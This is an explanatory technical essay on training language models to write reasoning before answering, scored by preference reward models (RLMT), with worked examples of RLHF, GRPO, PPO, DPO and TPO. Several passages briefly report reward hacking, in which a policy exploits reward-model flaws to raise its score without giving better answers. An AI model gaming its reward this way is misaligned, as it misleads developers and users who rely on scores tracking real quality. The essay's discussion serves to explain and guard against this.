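# Training Language Models to Reason Before They Answer, with Preference Reward Models

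## From preference training to models that reason first

A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, writes text one small piece at a time. In recent years developers have trained these models to write out some reasoning before they answer. This practice became common in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT) extends it to requests that have no single right answer, such as requests for an essay outline or advice. The model reasons first, and a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answer that follows. RLMT combines parts of two older methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

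### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for any prompt x the model defines a probability distribution over outputs y, written π(y|x).

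In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training favours those that earned a high score. The rule for choosing actions is called a policy. For a language model, the action is the output and the policy is the model itself. Further training shifts probability from some outputs to others. If a model asked to name a vegetable answers "carrot" 30% of the time and "leek" 2% of the time, training that rewards "leek" will raise its probability above 2%.

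The first and largest stage is pretraining, which uses an enormous collection of text to adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot about language and many facts, but it only continues text. Given the question "How do I keep basil alive indoors?", it may well produce three more questions about herbs, because many web pages look like that. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

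Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose approach much later work followed, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers. SFT teaches a model to answer a prompt instead of merely continuing it, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its limits in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Good example answers are slow and expensive to write. Qualities like tone or creativity also have no single correct answer to imitate, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

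### Turning comparisons into a score

RLHF starts from that last observation. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to grade each answer with a number, people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, but asking them to choose the best of several answers worked. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking provided up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

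These pairs train a preference reward model. Typically it is itself a language model with the final layer, the one that produces next-token probabilities, swapped for a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y): the score of answer y to prompt x. What links scores to choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two answers a and b to the same prompt,

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

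The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will pick answer a about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73% as 2 and 1, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

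Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose a. If the person chose b, which had a probability of only 27% under the formula, the loss is 1.31, and training raises b's score relative to a's.

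The resulting reward model is imprecise, partly because people disagree. In the InstructGPT project, two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data with about 70% accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues also note that the preferences are mostly those of their labelers and researchers, not any broader notion of human values.

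### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, the language model can practise. It receives a prompt, writes a complete answer and gets one score. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers that score well. If the score were all that counted, training would maximise the average of r(x, y). In practice the objective has a second term:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

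Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy differs from that copy. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

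The term is easier to grasp for a single answer, where Ziegler and colleagues write it as a deduction from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as probable as it was under the reference policy. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the answer loses about 0.3 points. A large shift in probability is therefore worthwhile only if the gain in score outweighs this penalty.

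The penalty restrains the policy because the reward model has learned from a certain range of text, and its scores may mean little outside that range. Ziegler and colleagues warn that without this restraint, a policy trained to raise a score for positive sentiment would end up writing incoherent text. The same danger exists with subtler scores, because a policy can exploit flaws in the reward model to raise its score without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. The penalty makes this harder, though it cannot repair a bad reward model.

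RLHF worked well enough to become standard. The labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many. However, the method doesn't require a model to reason before it answers. A model trained this way can still work through a problem in its reply, but the user sees everything it writes, from the first token onwards.

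### The RLVR objective

Some replies can be scored without modelling human preferences. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert compares two prompts. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, and scoring the reply requires judging its clarity, accuracy and completeness. The other asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a few lines of code can check whether the final number in the reply is 77. Programming tasks can be scored in a similar way, by running the model's code against a set of tests.

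RLVR builds on such checks. The policy writes a reasoning trace z and then an answer y, and a rule takes the place of the learned score. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the objective as

maximise over π: E[ 1{y = y*} ], with z and y both drawn from π(·|x).

The expression 1{y = y*} equals 1 if the answer matches the correct answer y* and 0 if it does not, so the average is the share of answers that are right. The rule can be looser than an exact match, and the name reflects this. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Tulu 3*. Lambert recalls that they first planned to call the rewards "ground truth", but "verifiable" fitted better because many different programs can pass the same tests. Developers often keep a small KL penalty here too.

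This objective rewards the trace only indirectly, when it makes a correct answer more likely, but that turns out to be a strong enough signal. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with one reward for correct answers and another for putting its reasoning between the prescribed tags, but none for the content of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training while the outputs grew steadily longer. The company did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking in large training runs.

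### What falls between the two

RLHF can score a reply to almost any request, because people can compare almost any two replies, but it trains the model to answer without reasoning first. RLVR trains the model to reason, but it needs a program that can check whether a reply succeeds, so it can't be used for most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

Evidence suggests that models trained to reason about mathematics do not readily apply the habit to other tasks. DeepSeek found R1-Zero weak at writing and open-domain questions. Bhaskar and colleagues compared open reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics with ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and the reasoning models scored lower. Because these reasoning models had little or no training on such requests, their lower scores show poor transfer. Reasoning might still help with everyday requests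 if models were trained for that purpose.

A meal plan, one of the tasks that Bhaskar and colleagues mention, illustrates how reasoning first might help. A parent wants five weekday dinners for a family of four. One child has a nut allergy, the food must cost less than $60, Thursday leaves only half an hour for cooking, and there is half a cabbage to use up. A model that answers directly chooses Monday's dinner before it has written anything about Thursday's. It also has a fixed amount of computation for the first token of its reply, however complicated the request, as Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Thinking LLMs*. If Friday's dinner brings the total to $64, the model has already written the other four dinners into its answer.

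With a reasoning trace, the model can list the conditions and draft a plan with meals costing $9, $12, $11, $14 and $18. It can then add up the costs, find that the total is $4 over the limit, and replace Friday's salmon with a $12 cabbage gratin, which brings the total to $58 and uses the cabbage. On a second pass, it may notice that Thursday's pesto contains nuts. The parent normally sees only the corrected plan.

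A program with a price list could verify the total cost of that plan, and another could search the ingredients for nuts, but no program can establish that the family would like to eat these dinners. People shown two plans can say which they prefer, and a preference reward model learns from those choices. RLMT combines the reasoning trace from RLVR with the learned score from RLHF.

### From chain of thought to RLMT

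The idea of having a model write out its steps predates both RLVR and RLMT. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt could get a model to do this without further training. With eight examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached the best accuracy of the time on a set of mathematical word problems. The technique improved arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. However, Wu and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis which found that it did not help on tasks that involve no mathematics or logic.

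Wu and colleagues thought that reasoning should be useful more widely, such as for planning a story's structure and characters or understanding what the user is asking for. Their Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), from October 2024, is the forerunner of RLMT. A model writes several outputs for each prompt, each containing a thought and a response. A judge model is given only the responses, and training favours the complete output with the best response over the one with the worst. At first, asking for thoughts made the answers worse. After several rounds of training, the model did better than a version trained the same way to answer directly, which suggests that a model has to learn how to use a reasoning trace for such tasks.

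Lambert credits OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, with the first successful use of RLVR. R1, unlike R1-Zero, also had some preference training. In its second stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference reward models on general requests, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more training with them risked reward hacking. A reasoning model had therefore already been trained with a learned preference score when Bhaskar and colleagues introduced RLMT in September 2025. They made that score the main training signal and applied it to ordinary user requests from the start of reinforcement learning. To measure the effect of the reasoning trace, they also trained a matching model without reasoning for each reasoning model.

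## How a score on the answer trains the reasoning before it

For RLMT's combination of a reasoning trace and a learned score, Bhaskar and colleagues state the objective as

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ], with z drawn from π(·|x) and y drawn from π(·|x, z).

The trace z influences which answer y the model writes, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. The score therefore depends on how good the answer is, whether the trace before it is tidy or clumsy and full of abandoned ideas. Training still changes the trace because of how reinforcement learning uses the score to update the model's parameters.

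### The gradient

Training moves the parameters in small steps along the gradient (written ∇), the direction that raises the average score fastest. A small change in the parameters can't be followed through the text to the score, because text consists of separate tokens. The change makes the word "gratin" slightly more probable, but in any particular answer the word either appears or doesn't. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the objective therefore can't be differentiated directly, which is why developers usually use reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods differentiate the probabilities of the outputs instead, and treat each score as a fixed number.

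The probability of a whole output is the probability of the trace times the probability of the answer given that trace:

π(z, y|x) = π(z|x) · π(y|x, z).

The average score J is the sum, over all possible traces and answers, of this probability times r(x, y). Only the probabilities depend on the parameters. For any probability p, ∇p = p · ∇log p, and substituting this into the sum turns it back into an average over the model's own outputs:

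∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ( ∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y|x, z) ) ].

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the trace and the answer each have their own term, and the same score multiplies both. Moving along ∇log π(z|x) makes the trace more probable. Each term is itself a sum over tokens. *SLPO* (2026), a paper about models that reason in hidden numerical states, gives the log-probability of an output with ordinary written reasoning as a sum over the tokens of the trace plus a sum over the tokens of the answer.

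As it stands, the formula is noisy. If every score happens to be positive, each output the model samples becomes more probable, and good outputs gain on bad ones only because their push is larger. The usual cure is to subtract a baseline b, such as the average score for the prompt:

∇J = E[ (r(x, y) − b) · ( ∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y|x, z) ) ].

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) includes a proof that subtracting b from r leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters, so their gradients add up to zero, and still do when they are all multiplied by the same b. The difference r − b is called the advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

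What happens to the trace is easier to see after averaging over all the answers that could follow it. Let V(z) be the average score of those answers. The trace's part of the gradient is then

E[ (V(z) − b) · ∇log π(z|x) ].

Training favours traces in proportion to how well the answers after them tend to score, even though nobody scores the traces themselves. Suppose a model asked for the family meal plan begins by listing the conditions 20% of the time, and its answers then average 10 points. The other 80% of the time it starts choosing dinners at once, and its answers average 5. The overall average is 6, so the advantages are +4 and −1. Training a real model spreads the change over billions of parameters, but if a single parameter set the log-odds between these two openings, the average gradient would be 0.2 × 4 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.8. Increasing that parameter by 0.4, half the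 gradient, would raise the share of traces that begin with a list from 20% to about 27%.

### One step of GRPO

The gradient formula needs a baseline, and algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, calculates it from other outputs for the same prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues got their best results with GRPO.

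Suppose the model writes four outputs for the meal-plan prompt, each with its own trace and answer. The training software removes the traces, and the reward model gives the four answers 2, 5, 8 and 13 points, for a mean of 7.

| Output | Score | Score minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −5 | −1.23 |
| B | 5 | −2 | −0.49 |
| C | 8 | +1 | +0.25 |
| D | 13 | +6 | +1.48 |

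Each output's advantage multiplies the gradient of every token in it, from the first word of the trace to the last word of the answer. If the model notes in output D's trace that pesto contains nuts, that sentence becomes more probable along with the rest of the output, while everything in output A becomes less probable.

The advantages always add up to zero, so an output can have a positive advantage only if another in its group has a negative one. If the other three answers had scored 10, 12 and 14, the mean would have been 11 and output C's score of 8 would have given it an advantage of −3. Comparing scores within a group suits a preference reward model, because its scores are meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* gives this as a reason for the design. The group mean includes the output's own score, which shrinks the average gradient slightly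 (by an eighth in a group of eight) but does not change its direction.

The last column shows the version in *DeepSeekMath*, which also divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 4.06. This puts all prompts on the same scale, whether their scores are far apart or close together. The drawback with learned scores is that a slight preference can produce a strong training signal. For example, scores of 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 have a standard deviation of only 0.07, so the best output gets +1.41, almost as much as output D. Yet under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.1 means that people would prefer the better answer only about 52% of the time.

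Bhaskar and colleagues give the formula without the division. However, verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a documentation page for the software library they used, describes the division as something users have to switch off, so their runs may have included it. The same page reports a criticism that GRPO makes outputs artificially long, especially wrong ones. One cause is that the original formula averages over the tokens of each output, so a bad output is penalized less per token if it is long. For example, an advantage of −5 comes to −0.02 per token in an output of 250 tokens but −0.005 in one of 1,000.

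Checkable tasks and learned scores also differ in which prompts affect training. Mishra and colleagues point out that when the outputs for a math problem are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Scores from a preference reward model rarely tie, so almost every prompt produces some update, even when the differences between scores mean little.

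### Keeping each update small

Sampling is expensive, and it is tempting to make several updates from one batch of outputs. The gradient formula assumes, however, that the outputs came from the current policy, and after one update they no longer do. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated updates on the same samples often change the policy so much that they wreck it. Their remedy, which GRPO adopted, uses the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that sampled it. With A for the advantage, the objective for each token is

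min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. If a token had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it and its advantage is +6, raising its probability increases the objective only up to 12%. Above 12%, the clipped term stays at 1.2 × 6 = 7.2, so raising the probability further does not increase the objective. If the advantage is −5 instead, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 8%.

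Taking the smaller of the two terms lets training correct an update that went the wrong way. Suppose the probability of the token with advantage −5 has risen to 15%. The clipped term is then −6 and the unclipped term is −7.5. The objective uses the unclipped term, which increases as the probability falls, so training can lower the probability again.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. With ε at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, it was −0.39, because training left the policy far worse than random on one task. These tests used small networks, so the scores don't carry over to language models, though the method did. In the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so the step follows the policy gradient.

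GRPO also has a KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* adds it to the training loss as a separate term instead of deducting it from the score, so the penalty doesn't affect the comparison of scores within the group.

### PPO and its value model

Clipping comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced and RLHF projects commonly use. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final score from the text so far. This prediction serves as the baseline, so PPO does not need a group of outputs to find one.

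Because this prediction changes as the text grows, PPO can give different tokens different advantages. Suppose the value model predicts 7 points for the meal-plan prompt. The prediction rises to 9 after the trace lists the family's conditions, then drops to 4 when the trace puts pesto on Thursday's menu. The finished answer scores 3. In the simplest version of the method, the advantage of each stretch of text is the change in the prediction, so the list gets +2, the pesto −5 and the remainder −1. With a baseline of 7, GRPO would give every token here −4. PPO usually combines such changes over longer stretches using generalized advantage estimation, as Bhaskar and colleagues did in their PPO runs.

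All this depends on the value model predicting scores well. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for not using a value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to make accurate at every token when the reward model gives only one score, at the very end. A reasoning trace makes the second problem worse, because the value model has to predict the score of an answer that the policy hasn't started writing.

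### DPO on the model's own outputs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs instead of advantages. Rafailov and colleagues designed it to learn directly from human comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. RLMT and TPO instead use it with outputs generated by the model itself and preferences determined by a reward model's scores. If training pairs the best output with the worst, as TPO does, output D (13 points) becomes the chosen output, output A (2 points) becomes the rejected one, and B and C are not used.

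Let w be the whole chosen output, trace included, and l the whole rejected output. The loss for the pair is

−log sigmoid( β · log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − β · log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ) ).

This is the reward model's loss from the Bradley–Terry formula, with each score replaced by β times a log ratio. The substitution works because, for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, this product equals the reward up to a constant that cancels.

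At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the chosen output, D, ten times as probable and the rejected output, A, a tenth as probable. With β at 0.1, the difference between the two terms is about 0.46, the sigmoid gives 0.61 and the loss falls to 0.49. The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one. Its strength is proportional to one minus the sigmoid, which falls from 0.5 to 0.39 in this example, so the gradient weakens as the policy favors D more strongly over A. The log-probability of an output includes that of its trace, so DPO trains the trace too.

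DPO does not use the size of the gap between the two scores, so a pair scored 13 and 2 counts the same in the loss as a pair scored 7.1 and 6.9.

It can also work with outdated samples. Bhaskar and colleagues call their version on-policy because the pairs come from the model they are training, not from a public dataset. But they drew the samples only once, from the initial model, while PPO and GRPO draw new ones at every step. *DeepSeekMath* reports an experiment that suggests this matters. A model with 1.3 billion parameters was fine-tuned on correct solutions to math problems, sampled either from the starting model or from the current one. The two versions did about equally well early in training, when the current model was still much like the starting model and their samples hardly differed, but later the version with fresh samples did clearly better.

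### The TPO loop

TPO avoids part of this problem by running DPO in rounds. *Thinking LLMs* starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that already follows instructions, and prompts it to write its thoughts first. One round goes as follows.

1. The current model writes eight outputs for each of 5,000 instructions that no earlier round has used.
2. The software separates the thoughts from the answers and passes only the answers to a judge model, which scores them.
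3. The best and the worst answer for each instruction form a pair, together with the thoughts that came before them.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
5. The new model begins the next round, and the old pairs are thrown away.

Wu and colleagues trained for up to four rounds. They used two judges: ArmoRM, which gives each answer a score, and Self-Taught Evaluator, which compares two answers at a time. Because judges that compare answers can be biased towards whichever comes first, they ran every pairing in both orders, then converted the wins into Elo ratings, as used in chess. With eight answers, this takes 56 comparisons per instruction.

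Two additions keep the loop stable. When an output doesn't follow the required format, so that the software can't tell the thoughts from the answer, it can serve as the rejected half of a pair. The second addition is a deduction for length, because some judges prefer longer answers and each round would otherwise make the model wordier. The method normalises both the scores and the lengths within a group, as GRPO does with scores, and subtracts ρ times the normalised length from the normalised score. (This ρ is a fixed setting between 0 and 0.5, unrelated to PPO's ratio.)

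The deduction can change which output scores highest. In the example, suppose answers A and B have 500 words each, C has 200 and D has 800. The normalised lengths are 0, 0, −1.41 and +1.41. With ρ at 0.5, C's score rises from 0.25 to 0.95, while D's falls from 1.48 to 0.77. C would now be chosen, along with the trace that led to it.

### Settings in the RLMT experiments

Bhaskar and colleagues trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the following settings.

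| Setting | GRPO and PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 7,560 | 7,560 |
| Outputs per prompt | 8, from the current model | 8, from the initial model |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 |
| Passes through the data | 1 (120 steps) | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 (0.0000003 for warm-started instruct models) | 0.0000003 |
| Restraint | KL coefficient 0.001 | β = 0.1 |

In a GRPO run, each step therefore uses 512 outputs, and the whole run uses about 60,000. An output can be up to 4,096 tokens long. The model samples at a temperature of 0.7, which makes it somewhat more likely to pick tokens that were already probable.

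This is a small amount of training with a very light KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, forty times the RLMT coefficient, and sampled 64 outputs per question. If the RLMT runs subtracted the penalty from the score, making an output 20 times as probable would lower its score by 0.003 points, whereas the reward model's scores had a standard deviation of about 13.6. The short run and low learning rate probably do more than the penalty to keep the policy close to where it started.

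### One signal for every token

Multiplying a whole output by one number is simple, but it cannot separate the good parts of a trace from the bad. Suppose output D's trace claims that pesto contains no nuts, then puts chilli on Thursday's menu because it is quicker to make. The answer is safe and scores 13, so every token in the output gets +6, and training reinforces the false claim about pesto along with the rest.

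*TACO* (2026), which deals with models that write and run code while solving a problem, describes errors in both directions. Useless code gains probability whenever the final answer is right, and correct early reasoning loses probability when a later step makes the answer wrong. For example, the trace in output A may have added up the costs correctly before the answer left out a dinner.

Mishra and colleagues prove that GRPO gives every token of an output the same credit when the only reward comes at the end, which they call a credit assignment failure. They also found that each update carries little information. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using groups of 2, 4 and 8 outputs, the outputs' contributions to the gradient lay mostly along about two directions, whatever the group size. Larger groups still sped up learning, apparently because they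 gave a better estimate of those directions.

The policy gradient is right on average, even though a single output can push it in the wrong direction. If the false claim about pesto usually leads to a menu with nuts, and the reward model gives such menus lower scores, traces with the claim will average below the baseline over many samples and become rarer. But averaging takes a lot of samples, and an RLMT run uses each prompt only once, with eight outputs, so mistakes have to cancel out across similar traces for different prompts.

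More samples would not help if the reward model did not account for the nuts. A careless trace would then score as high as a careful one, so training would not favor the careful one.

Several methods try to give more precise credit. *DeepSeekMath* tested one that scores each reasoning step, but this requires a reward model that can judge the trace. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) instead samples several answers after each thought. The thought's advantage depends on all of its answers, and each answer also gets its own advantage. Suppose a careless trace leads to answers worth 13, 3 and 2 points, and a careful one to answers worth 9, 8 and 10. With one answer each, the careless trace could score higher, 13 to 9. With all three, it averages 6 points and the careful trace averages 9. The paper applies this to latent reasoning, where the thoughts are hidden numerical states rather than text, but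 the arithmetic would be the same for written traces. The method requires generating and scoring more answers.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) keeps one answer per trace and divides the advantage unevenly among the tokens. One version masks tokens, measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change, and gives more credit to the tokens whose masking changes them most. The method consistently outperformed GRPO on mathematical benchmarks. An essay or a meal plan has no short final answer whose probability the method could track this way, and the paper leaves open-ended tasks to future work.

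## Getting a model to write its reasoning first

Before RLMT can improve a model's reasoning traces, the model has to write them, mark where they end, and then answer. Asking for the traces in the prompt, without doing anything else, makes ordinary chat models worse.

### Asking is not enough

Wu and colleagues measured the effect on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 user requests. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for answer length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 24.9 when it answered directly and 17.3 when prompted to write its thoughts first. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, its score fell from 20.6 to 14.1.

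A much larger model's scores fell even more. When Bhaskar and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan its response between two tags and then reply, its AlpacaEval score dropped from 42.0 to 21.8. Its WildBench score dropped from 16.3 to −14.5, on a scale from −100 to 100 where 0 means about as good as GPT-4's reference answers.

Wu and colleagues attribute their result to earlier training, which heavily optimised such models for direct answers. Chat models were probably rarely trained to reply after a page of their own planning. The answers in their test also shrank from about 2,900 characters to 1,700, perhaps because some of the content had moved into the thoughts. The mathematics results fit the explanation too, because earlier training had taught the model to show its working. Without a thought prompt, it still worked through school word problems in its reply and got 79.2% right,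 compared with 69.7% when the prompt told it to output only the number.

Direct-answer training may not be the only cause. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that prompting for reasoning also made models worse at following simple instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. The 15 models tested included some already tuned to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. Base models, which have not been trained to answer directly, also gain nothing from a thought prompt, but their scores start so low that this is weak evidence. Still, training can make reasoning useful outside mathematics. *R2-Write* (2026) found that reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on two writing benchmarks, though the gain was much smaller than in mathematics.

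Developers can accept the poor start and rely on later training to correct it, teach the model with examples, or begin with a base model that does not tend to answer directly.

### Starting from a thought prompt

TPO starts by prompting the model to think, even though the results are poor at first. *Thinking LLMs* describes two prompts for this. The generic one asks for a comprehensive answer and lets the model write down its thought process first, in any form. The specific one requires the thoughts to include a draft answer and an evaluation of that draft. For the family meal plan, a model with the generic prompt might list the conditions or only remark that dinners should be healthy. With the specific prompt, it has to write out five dinners and criticise them before it writes the final menu. The specific prompt gives the developer more control, but the developer has to know what kind of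 thinking helps.

The specific prompt produced thoughts almost three times as long as the generic prompt's and a slightly lower starting score, 16.4 on AlpacaEval. After one round of training, the models with thoughts scored 31.0 (specific) and 32.8 (generic), below the 37.6 of a model trained the same way to answer directly. Both models with thoughts overtook it in the second round. The specific prompt led to the highest score, 52.5 after three rounds, but the two prompts were almost level after four. The choice of prompt seems to matter less than having enough rounds.

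Both prompts require a fixed phrase or marker before the final answer so that software can find it. Wu and colleagues found that the rate of outputs without a usable marker fluctuated during training and was sometimes hard to control, so TPO uses these outputs as rejected examples. They usually made up no more than 10% of the rejected examples in a round, though the specific prompt produced more of them. Training pairs that include these failures mostly teach the model to keep to the format, and teach it little about which thoughts lead to good answers.

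This approach needs a starting model that can follow the prompt, but no teacher model or example traces. The first round or two of training go towards recovering the performance the model loses when given the prompt.

### Starting from examples

A warm start teaches the model the format before reinforcement learning begins. Bhaskar and colleagues took about 6,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 collection, none of which they reused for reinforcement learning, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer them. Gemini's own reasoning trace is not accessible, so they added an instruction to each prompt asking for a detailed plan between tags, followed by the response. The instruction also said that the plan should not mention having been requested. The examples therefore include the plan Gemini wrote for display but not any hidden reasoning that came before it, so some of its answers may rest on steps that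 the student model is never trained on.

Supervised fine-tuning on these examples raises the log-probability of the whole output. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a warm start for mathematics, gives the objective as

maximise over π: E[ log π(y, z|x) ],

where the average is over the example set. Unlike the policy gradient, this involves no score, so training makes every token of the teacher's text more probable, whether or not it helped. In RLMT this takes two passes through 6,003 examples, or about 750 small updates.

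For comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same Gemini answers with the plans removed. The table shows average scores across three chat benchmarks (WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHardV2) before any reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Before | After answers only | After plans and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −28.4 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.8 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
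| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.1 | 18.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.1 | 17.1 | 21.1 |

Planning hurt performance at first, but training on a few thousand examples was enough to make it help. In all four cases, the model trained to plan did better than the one trained only to answer.

The warm start can also damage a model that is already well trained. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost two points on chat. Its score fell from 75.4 to 60.5 on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and from 74.6 to 62.6 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning later recovered most of the loss on MMLU-Redux but little of the loss in mathematics.

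The results might have depended on using Gemini as the teacher, because it is a reasoning model. To check, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.1-8B experiment with examples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, keeping the prompts and settings the same. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning model averaged 42.4 across all seven benchmarks, compared with 42.1 with Gemini's examples, and again beat its non-reasoning counterpart, so the benefit doesn't depend on Gemini. But both teachers are strong commercial models that wrote plans on request, so this experiment doesn't test how a model would do without a teacher.

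Other projects use simulated reasoning in the same way. For *DR Tulu* (2025), a system that searches for sources and writes research reports, GPT-5 produced example runs with simulated reasoning, searches and answers. The developers wanted these examples to improve DR Tulu's early attempts and so speed up reinforcement learning.

### Examples without a reasoning teacher

Pang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *BOLT*, wanted long reasoning traces without copying them from a model that already produced them. They tried elaborate prompts, then systems in which one model acted and another judged, but neither worked reliably. They succeeded by writing ten examples by hand. Each contains a request, followed by a long passage of reasoning and then an answer. The reasoning includes an analysis of the problem, a plan, attempts at alternatives and reflection on them.

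They put some of these examples in the prompt and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct respond to a large set of public requests in the same style. Software removed the outputs that broke the format. A reward model then scored only the answers, because no reward model for the thoughts existed. Pang and colleagues discarded outputs scoring below the 30th percentile and kept the best remaining one for each request, which left 220,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

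Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's scores collapsed when Bhaskar and colleagues told it to plan, but the same model could supply useful training data once it had examples to follow and a filter had removed its weaker attempts. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not reliably produce usable reasoning traces even with examples, so the method needs a fairly strong model to start with.

Fine-tuning and several rounds of DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 18.3 to 44.1 on a style-adjusted version of Arena-Hard. Starting from the base model instead gave 41.3, so most of the benefit did not depend on the instruct model's earlier training. BOLT used about 37 times as many warm-start examples as RLMT, and the fine-tuning alone took about six hours on eight H100 processors for a model of this size. It also still uses the 70B model as a teacher for the smaller ones, although the style of reasoning they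 learn comes from ten human-written examples.

### Zero training

A base model continues the text it is given, so Bhaskar and colleagues gave it the beginning of a transcript. A fixed prefix describes a conversation in which an assistant first plans a response inside one pair of tags and then writes it inside another. The user's request follows, and the text ends where the assistant's turn begins. Reinforcement learning starts from what the model writes next.

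Whether this works depends heavily on the algorithm. The table shows averages on the same three chat benchmarks for models that reason first.

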